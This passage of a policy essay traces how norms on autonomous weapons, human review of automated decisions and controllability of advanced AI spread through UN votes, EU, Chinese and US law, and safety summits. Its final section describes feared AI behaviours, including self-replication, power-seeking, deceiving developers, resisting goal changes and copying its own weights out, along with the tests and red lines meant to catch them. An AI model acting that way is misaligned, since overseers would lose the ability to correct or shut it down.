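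The wording of these texts looks like plain adoption. They use "meaningful human control" much as the campaign does, and a Costa Rican foundation that belongs to the campaign helped organise the Belén meeting. But the governments' motive seems to fit what Acharya calls norm subsidiarity. They were writing a rule because more powerful governments wouldn't, and they did so in regional forums where no great power had a veto. Latin American governments had done this before with their 1967 treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region, and ECOWAS had adopted a binding convention on small arms in 2006.

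Some countries outside the CCW have no vote in it. Their exclusion from the talks led to a protest on the last day of the November 2026 conference, when the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

### The votes

Every state has a vote in the General Assembly, where Austria and its partners have proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The table shows the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

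| Year | Disarmament committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That the CCW complete its elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Committee vote only | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

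The number of yes votes for the UN resolutions has barely changed, and small shifts mostly reflect which states were present to vote. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the 2024 rise between the committee and the full Assembly to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded yes votes only in the Assembly. The resolutions' requests have become steadily stronger, however, so governments are accepting more each year even though the totals are nearly flat. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* notes that the 2024 resolution was the first to mandate talks that included all states.

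The United States made the most important change of sides, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. Israel moved from abstention to opposition over the same period. India moved from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024. China abstained in 2023 and 2024 and was not among the five opponents in October 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists those five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

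In 2025 the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI that went beyond autonomous weapons, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5 (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Russia gave a narrower reason in 2023, when its delegate told the committee that the text on autonomous weapons sought to undermine the CCW's work (United Nations, *First Committee Report 2023*). That objection was reasonable at the time, but it became much harder to believe three years later, when Russia blocked negotiations inside the CCW itself.

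### The Political Declaration and the summits

Governments that disliked the idea of a treaty could support voluntary texts instead. The State Department's Political Declaration on responsible military AI had 58 endorsers by late 2024, most of them American allies or partners. Its first version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's own phrase. The final version kept "appropriate care" but dropped the reference to human judgment. Endorsers do promise safeguards, including the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

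The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have lost support. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

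Nothing at A Coruña was legally binding, so the drop counts against a common explanation of the great powers' behaviour, that they accept the norm and object only to making it law. The greater detail may have put some governments off, since principles about how to run their own forces constrain them more than a vote to hold talks. Journalists at the time also blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, which has little to do with weapons. There have been only three summits, and the US presidency changed hands between the second and the third, so nobody can separate these causes.

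### Geneva, September 2026

The CCW expert group had until the end of 2026 to finish its elements. Its Dutch chair had been revising a "rolling text" since 2024, and by 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes both "judgement" and "control", the nouns favoured by the opposing camps. It relies on "context-appropriate" to define how much human involvement is required, which "meaningful" and "appropriate" had failed to do.

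Support for that text grew quickly. Automated Decision Research, which counts positions on the campaign's behalf, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that the number of states accepting it as a basis for negotiations rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belong to the CCW, a little over half of its members. At some time, 130 states have expressed support for a binding instrument in general.

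The group adopted its report at the start of September. Opposition from the United States and Russia had put the outcome in doubt until the last day, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). All 128 parties accepted a text that characterises lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News described this as a first step towards treaty talks in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The title of a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026), questions whether the parties actually agreed. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the report understated the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiating from.

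### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years. In October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting.

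Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the EU's customary right to speak, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), and on Monday Russia blocked the agenda. The best account of the rest of the week is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), though his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared that nobody seemed able to explain.

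The majority then gave way in stages overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft text still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both were gone by half past three, and shortly before five the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.

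Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. States now have a task and a date, 2028, but every later step needs consensus again, including moving from an instrument to a binding protocol.

The American role is also in dispute. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, and the United States had proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, whereas American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. The Americans also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week. China, Iran, Ukraine and many NATO members said they supported a new protocol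 or would at least accept one. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred something non-binding. The Guardian puts France and Germany in this group too, which seems inconsistent with the call they had joined in October. They may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result.

China's willingness carried little risk because Russia was certain to object. It was also consistent with the 2022 paper, since a protocol that banned only weapons with all five features would not restrict China's programmes.

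### Has this norm cascaded?

Judged only by the number of supporting states, the norm passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states in the first vote. This is unusual for a cascade, which should begin slowly and then speed up. The rise from 46 to 76 backers of a specific text in about eight months looks more like a cascade. Many of those governments faced no known campaign at home, and some joined through a collective statement by the African Group, which is how socialization among peers would work.

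Public demand for a treaty has not been enough to persuade some of the holdouts. A survey by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents supported one, but Britain did not join the October call.

It is harder to say how many states could breach this norm than it is for nuclear weapons. Cheap drones and image-recognition software are widely available, so most of the 163 governments that voted yes in 2026 are giving up an option they really have, even if they do not use it now. In this respect, their votes mean more than those of non-nuclear states on nuclear command.

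By contrast, the condition about critical states is not met. The United States, Russia and Israel vote against the resolutions, and Lex International also counts India among the main opponents of negotiations. Their absence does not defeat the norm's purpose if that purpose is to protect civilians, because, as with landmines, one state's restraint spares civilians whatever its enemies do. But an army that needs a working radio link to every drone is at a disadvantage if its enemy can jam the link and needs none itself. This disadvantage matters most to adopters that are at war.

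There is very little evidence on breaches. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been capable of attacking without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. This denial is closer to an excuse than to a defence, because the manufacturer accepted that the button ought to be there. But no government suffered much for the episode, and by Jurkovich's standard the lack of a reaction matters more than the denial. In Geneva in 2026, Brazil's delegate said that such weapons were already in use, and the states that resisted a treaty mostly answered that existing law was sufficient.

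Campaigners take all this to mean that a large majority of governments support the norm, and that a few can block it only because the talks require consensus. The remedy, as Løvold concludes, is to negotiate a treaty in another forum, and the landmine treaty is the obvious model. A treaty without the great powers could still stigmatize uncontrolled weapons and put pressure on arms companies and allies.

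Sceptics argue that the majority of states has agreed to little beyond holding meetings. Some think new norms distract from applying the existing laws of war, a view that Sweijs and Romansky report but do not share. They argue that a norm spreads more easily when outsiders can verify compliance. Compliance with this norm is hard to verify because the same drone can fly with or without a human decision depending on a software setting, and the wreckage may not show which setting was used.

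The sceptics have the stronger case on whether the norm has cascaded. The votes measure support for a process, the governments with the most advanced weapons haven't accepted any minimum of control, and states in the one forum that includes them all could not agree to use the word "negotiate". But the campaigners are right that the norm still has some content. Even the Pentagon and the Chinese foreign ministry describe their own weapons as subject to human judgment or control, and neither defends weapons that operate without it. They refuse, however, to let anyone else decide how much control is enough. A treaty written outside the CCW could settle that for its members, but they would have to decide whether to accept the limits before Russia or the United States did.

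## Human oversight of automated decisions about people

Legislators in Europe, China, South Korea and some US states had already required one kind of human control over software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or flags welfare claims while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over whether to negotiate at all. The idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, seventeen years before the first EU-wide rule.

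### The right to a human in EU law

The European Union's current rule is Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm or agency may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

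The right to human intervention is weakest against the state, because many tax and welfare decisions are authorised by law. Such a law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't specify that human intervention has to be one of them.

The word "solely" leaves another gap, because a lender could have a clerk sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

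In the same judgment, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, rather than a right that each person has to claim. If it were only a right, an applicant who never learned that software had rejected her would get nothing from it. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) had already examined the choice between these two readings.

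In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states apparently had doubts too, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their compromise text of February 2026 had dropped the change. The member states settled their negotiating position in October, but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own.

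### The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members adopted AI principles together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as reported in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts 47 adherents. The principles call for safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight" (originally "human determination"), and for information that lets people challenge a result that harms them. They don't include a right to have a human look at one's case.

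The 2024 revision of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which isn't legally binding, also limited its call for plain explanations to "where feasible and useful". It added a call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves badly. With this provision on controllability, the OECD text now covers two of the four norms.

The Japan Times (2019) reported just before a G20 ministers' meeting in June 2019 that China and Russia had not signed the OECD principles. The G20 brought both countries in within weeks by copying the text. But the G20 (2019) "supports" only the principles for those who build and run AI systems, and "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. In a later statement, reproduced by Eye of Riyadh, G20 ministers supported both parts and promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities".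 That qualification makes it hard to see how a government could violate the text, which may be why China could accept a document under which AI developers should respect "democratic values".

UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021 has the most states behind it. The organisation had 193 member states at the time, not including the United States, which rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Under the recommendation, an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". People should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct a decision, which is close to Article 22. The recommendation also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined the consensus, which did not require any state to change its laws.

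### How Article 14 works

*The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (Burri 2022) traces how loose ethical norms about AI passed into the EU's draft AI Act without an intermediate treaty. Burri has trouble finding an ethical source for the Act's procedural duties, in which he includes human oversight, though the phrase has a clear precedent in the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group. More usefully, he contrasts the Act, which requires a procedure, with the weapons talks in Geneva, where diplomats discuss substantive "human control" of an attack.

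The procedure starts with classification, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A listed system is not high-risk if it only does a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Classification can be difficult. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18 percent were rated high-risk, 42 percent were rated low-risk, and the other 40 percent could not be clearly classified.

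The supplier of a high-risk system must then choose oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It can build them into the software or list them for the customer to carry out. Either way, the overseers must have the abilities listed in the first section, from understanding the system's limits to overriding it. They must also be free not to use the system in a particular case. The stop button must bring the system to a "safe state", since halting a benefits system halfway through a payment run could do more harm than letting it finish.

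The customer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guideline that explains Article 14 of the EU AI Act paragraph by paragraph, but it can't give a junior clerk the standing to overrule the decisions of a system that the director bought.

The two-person check on remote biometric identification is weaker than it sounds. The Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's own operator, so the check may add only one new reviewer. If each person independently approved 30% of false matches, both would approve 9%. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same faces. The rule can also be waived in policing and border control, where a false match can end in arrest or deportation.

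### The postponement of 2026

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a delay. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the amendment was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the Act, so without a standard for oversight, companies would have had to guess how much oversight was enough. The other reason was economic. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*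 (2026) quotes a Cypriot minister who called the amendment a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union".

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the change as neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Both agree that the duties survived. The European Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and none are in Article 14. But the article will apply to slightly fewer systems, because AI in industrial machinery will now come under separate rules.

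Citing missing standards is an excuse in the sense of the cascade test, because it implies that the duty is right and will apply later. Citing competitiveness is closer to a defence, because it treats oversight as a cost that Europe can weigh against growth. The EU showed that it can move fast when the same amendment banned apps that create nude images of real people, with effect from December 2026. Few companies wanted to defend those apps, but many would have had to pay for oversight. A second postponement would be harder to excuse, because by December 2027 the standards bodies will have had four and a half years to write the standards.

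### An applicant whom nobody read

If an employer's software rejects a job applicant and no person looks at her application, her recourse depends on where she lives.

| Law | Human involvement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | No solely automated decision outside three exceptions; human intervention on request in two of them | In force; amendment under negotiation |
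| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Trained people able to override or stop the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A person may demand an explanation and refuse a solely automated decision with a major effect on them | In force since November 2021 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | People must manage and supervise "high-impact" AI | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |
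| California, privacy regulations | Notice and a right to opt out, or an appeal to a human who can change the result | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| Colorado, AI law of 2024 | Appeal with human review if technically feasible | Postponed in 2025; a narrower law, due in January 2027, replaced it in May 2026 |

In the EU, a job applicant has an individual right to challenge an automated decision. She can demand that a person review it, complain to a data-protection authority or go to court, whether the employer is a bank or a ministry. The weakness is that someone has to know that software made the decision and care enough to object.

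California lets people opt out of some automated decisions by businesses, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it offers a human appeal. In hiring, it need not offer either if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability and the software works without unlawful discrimination. Smaller firms and public agencies are exempt because the underlying statute regulates larger businesses, so an official could use software to refuse someone benefits without breaching these rules. No general federal law fills the gap, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

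China's Article 24 looks surprisingly similar to European law. The applicant has a right of her own and can sue a company that ignores it, and the law formally covers state bodies. But the article allows automation until she objects, and it lacks the European right to contest the outcome. Legislators added a ban on unreasonable price discrimination after public anger at platforms that charged loyal customers more. If a state body violates the law, the remedy is mainly an order from its superiors or a regulator. The Chinese ethics texts follow roughly the same pattern, with strong duties on companies and no supervision of the state from outside it.

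China has regulated recommendation algorithms by administrative order since March 2022. Platforms that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. They must also provide for "manual intervention" on homepages and trending lists and present content there that fits mainstream values, so the people who intervene act on the state's behalf. Al-Maamari describes a similar requirement in the 2023 rules on generative AI, whose output has to follow the Core Socialist Values. One advantage of an administrative system over the European right is that a regulator can inspect an algorithm before anyone complains.

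South Korea combines the approaches. Under the AI Basic Act, the employer answers to a ministry for supervising the system, and the ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. The Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The country's data-protection law gives the applicant a personal right to refuse a fully automated decision or to have it explained.

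### Did Brussels export the rule?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through market size. She says this requires the EU to have a large market, strict rules and regulators able to enforce them. Companies must also be targeting people who can't easily move away, such as consumers, and must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe. Al-Maamari reports that the AI Act is expected to spread this way.

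Human oversight meets the last condition only in part. A supplier that builds an explanation screen and a stop button for European customers will probably ship them worldwide, since a second version would cost money. But a bank can hire reviewers for its German applicants and none for its American ones. Market size could therefore spread the software features of Article 14 to other countries without spreading the use of human reviewers.

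There is decent evidence that lawmakers elsewhere borrowed European wording. The Chinese and Korean data-protection laws both have articles on automated decisions that obviously resemble Article 22. Colorado's 2024 law, like the AI Act, classified some AI systems as "high-risk" and gave duties to their "deployers". Evidence that access to the EU market influenced other countries' rules is harder to find. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, which gives it leverage. Yet South Korea obtained that status in 2021, before it had a right concerning automated decisions. Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and relaxed it in 2025, so that companies may automate most decisions if they offer safeguards afterwards. The Commission still renewed Britain's status that December.

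Learning or emulation explains this better than market pressure does. The EU has also borrowed from others, as one of several users of the OECD's definition of an AI system. Copying has required little commitment. South Korea adopted a duty of supervision with a fine too small to matter much to a large company, and Colorado dropped most of its EU-style obligations before they had applied to anyone. The postponement has also put the EU, the supposed exporter of these rules, behind South Korea, where companies have had to supervise high-impact AI since January 2026, almost two years before Article 14 binds anyone in Europe.

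### Do overseers catch the errors?

All these laws depend on a person being able to tell when the machine is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

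The EU wants two people to check facial recognition matches. White and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this by giving them the lists of possible matches that a passport system produces. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. The Act's demand for "competence, training and authority" is therefore sensible, but ordinary job experience doesn't satisfy it.

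Other results are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to the same advice from a human expert. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had talked to the callers and could look up family records, so they could compare the score with other information. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly analyzed.

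This suggests that a reviewer helps most when she has information the system lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where humans alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so the share of tasks where a reviewer adds accuracy has probably shrunk.

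Ben Green (2022), of the University of Michigan School of Information, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the requirement makes it easier for agencies to justify buying flawed software. He proposes that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* includes trials of whether oversight works among its options for testing compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but describes them as resource-intensive.

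Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. UNESCO's recommendation treats it first as a way to ensure that some person or organisation is always responsible. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* argues more practically that if a system causes harm, it will matter whether the overseer followed the instructions. Oversight also provides an official whom claimants can appeal to and courts can question.

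The reply works only if the person held responsible could have acted differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone". A clerk with 300 files a day and two minutes for each could easily become one. The manager who set that caseload had more control over the outcome, and a law meant to assign responsibility should make it possible to hold the manager responsible.

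### Has this norm cascaded?

More states have adopted this norm than either of the two military ones. Nearly every state accepts it in a UNESCO text, and the EU, Britain, China and South Korea have made versions of it binding. Governments give something up by making these promises, since almost any of them can automate its tax or benefits office and many want to. Some governments also seem to have acted without much pressure at home, at least on the OECD and UNESCO texts, although price discrimination was a popular grievance in China.

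The condition about critical states matters less here because the harm mostly stays within the jurisdiction that allows it. The United States has no general federal rule, but that doesn't stop a Korean or a Spaniard from getting a human review. Governments therefore have little reason to fear falling behind a rival, apart from the cost to their companies, although that cost was enough to delay Article 14.

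This norm differs from the others most in that breaches of it have caused public scandals. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software to select people for checks, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically calculated welfare debts from averaged income data, with little human checking. Ministers defended it for years before conceding in a 2019 court case that such a debt was unlawful. Repayments and a royal commission followed. Australia had no equivalent of Article 22 at the time, so people there condemned the practice without a specific law against it. That is close to the evidence Jurkovich asks for, though much of the anger was about false debts and accusations, and might have been milder if the software had been accurate.

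## Keeping advanced AI systems under human control

Controllability, the fourth norm, concerns advanced AI systems that people might be unable to switch off. The Dutch and Australian governments, by contrast, could have switched off their benefits software at any point in those scandals. Scientists began promoting this norm before such advanced systems existed, and by 2026 Xi Jinping was warning about loss of control in a public speech.

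### Red lines from scientists

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. One principle is that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems. Another is that systems that can improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Most of the drafters worked in the United States or Europe, and they didn't specify who should impose those measures.

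Chinese scientists helped write the next set of texts. The Western AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. In March 2024, participants meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They also should not be able to mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. These red lines were much more exact than the Asilomar principles, since a tester can at least try to find out whether a model can copy itself to another server.

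Acharya argues that insider proponents of a norm need credibility with their own audience, and the Chinese participants in the dialogues had a lot of it. Andrew Yao had left Princeton to teach in Beijing, and Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work. Xue Lan, who has also taken part in the dialogues, chaired the committee behind China's 2019 principles and 2021 ethical norms.

Officials were using similar language within months. In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul warned of AI systems that replicate without "explicit human approval". That September, a Chinese standards committee listed self-replication and the pursuit of power among the risks of AI. The scientists may have influenced both texts, but researchers had been writing about these dangers for years, so officials could have learned of them elsewhere.

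Loss of control became an increasingly central concern as the dialogues continued in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. More than 200 researchers and former heads of state also signed a Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, as Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of one in early December.

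### What became of the Bletchley wording

Heads of government took up the subject at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration. In it, they warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but didn't specify what a developer should do if a model failed a test.

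The broad agreement didn't last. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 described loss of control much more precisely, but China didn't sign it. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a separate voluntary promise in Seoul to decide in advance which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This promise was closer to a norm than anything the governments had written, because it specified who would do what.

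The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley wording on loss of control, but only the United States endorsed the more precise version from Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement that no longer mentioned loss of control. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The hosts called their event the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

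The wording did survive in European law. A recital of the AI Act repeats the phrase about unintended issues of control almost word for word and attributes it to "international approaches", though recitals only explain the law and impose no duties.

### The norm in Chinese, European and American texts

The Chinese standards committee's text, the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, listed loss of control last among its ethical risks. It described a possible future in which an AI system acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave the subject far more weight. The drafters added a principle of preventing loss of control, called for AI to always remain under human control, and proposed measures such as circuit breakers that let people intervene in an emergency.

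Both versions are only guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI require many public services to pass a security assessment before launch, but the tests mostly examine a model's answers, for example on politics or discrimination, rather than whether anyone can stop the model. Lu describes the requirements on the underlying models as modest.

Between the two versions, China published *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for a foreign audience; the dig.watch site reproduces Xinhua's text. Safety is the tenth of its 13 points. The plan includes "security and controllability" among its principles and calls for risk testing, shared information about threats, and emergency response, but it doesn't mention loss of control. Loss of control was the subject of the scientists' meeting in Shanghai, held within days of the plan's release. China was mainly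 offering developing countries infrastructure and training, and may have thought a warning about losing control of AI would get in the way of that offer.

The EU has gone furthest in making controllability a legal duty. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to show companies how they can comply, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories have to examine four risks for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which closely matches the breach in the first section's table.

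Under the code, a company has to test its models for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having their goals changed. It can't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It also has to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

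The code has two large gaps. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite decisions. The Act also largely exempts research and development, so it may not cover a model that never goes on the market, even though companies usually have their most capable systems in the laboratory before releasing them.

American federal law does less. The reporting duty in Biden's order ended with the order in January 2025. Trump's 2026 memorandum defines controllability well, but it applies only to national-security systems. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to test whether they can control their models. A federal centre tests models that companies volunteer. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes American remarks that all of the companies' cooperation with the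 government has "been voluntary".

The strongest American duty comes from California state law, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

The next table applies the localization test, with the scientists' red lines as the foreign norm.

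| | Kept | Cut | Added | Prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Self-replication, power-seeking, the ability to stop a system | Absolute limits on what developers may build | State monitoring, early warning, sovereignty | The state is responsible for managing technology |
| EU | Self-replication, deception, the ability to direct and shut down a model | Fixed red lines, and most systems that never reach the market | Incident deadlines and fines | Makers must show that a product is safe before they sell it |
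| US federal government | Monitoring and corrective action | Duties on private developers | Protection against suppliers who might disable a system | Innovation comes first, and commanders answer for their tools |

The European explanation fits best. The EU has regulated machinery, toys and medical devices on this principle since the 1980s, long before it considered regulating AI. The principle explains the most surprising omission, because a product law barely covers something that nobody sells. It also explains why companies assess risks instead of following a list of forbidden capabilities. The Chinese and American explanations are weaker because commercial and military convenience would predict the same omissions.

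### The Mythos scare and the May agreement

Official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI had lapsed by early 2026. Their only formal session, which officials had called the first of several, took place in Geneva in May 2024. US officials wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation focused on American export controls (*Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race*, 2026). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said he had urged Trump's incoming team to resume the talks but found little interest.

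This changed after Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced its Mythos model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the American reversal to alarm about the model in both capitals, which led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Bessent had warned banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. On 19 May, a few days after Trump left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

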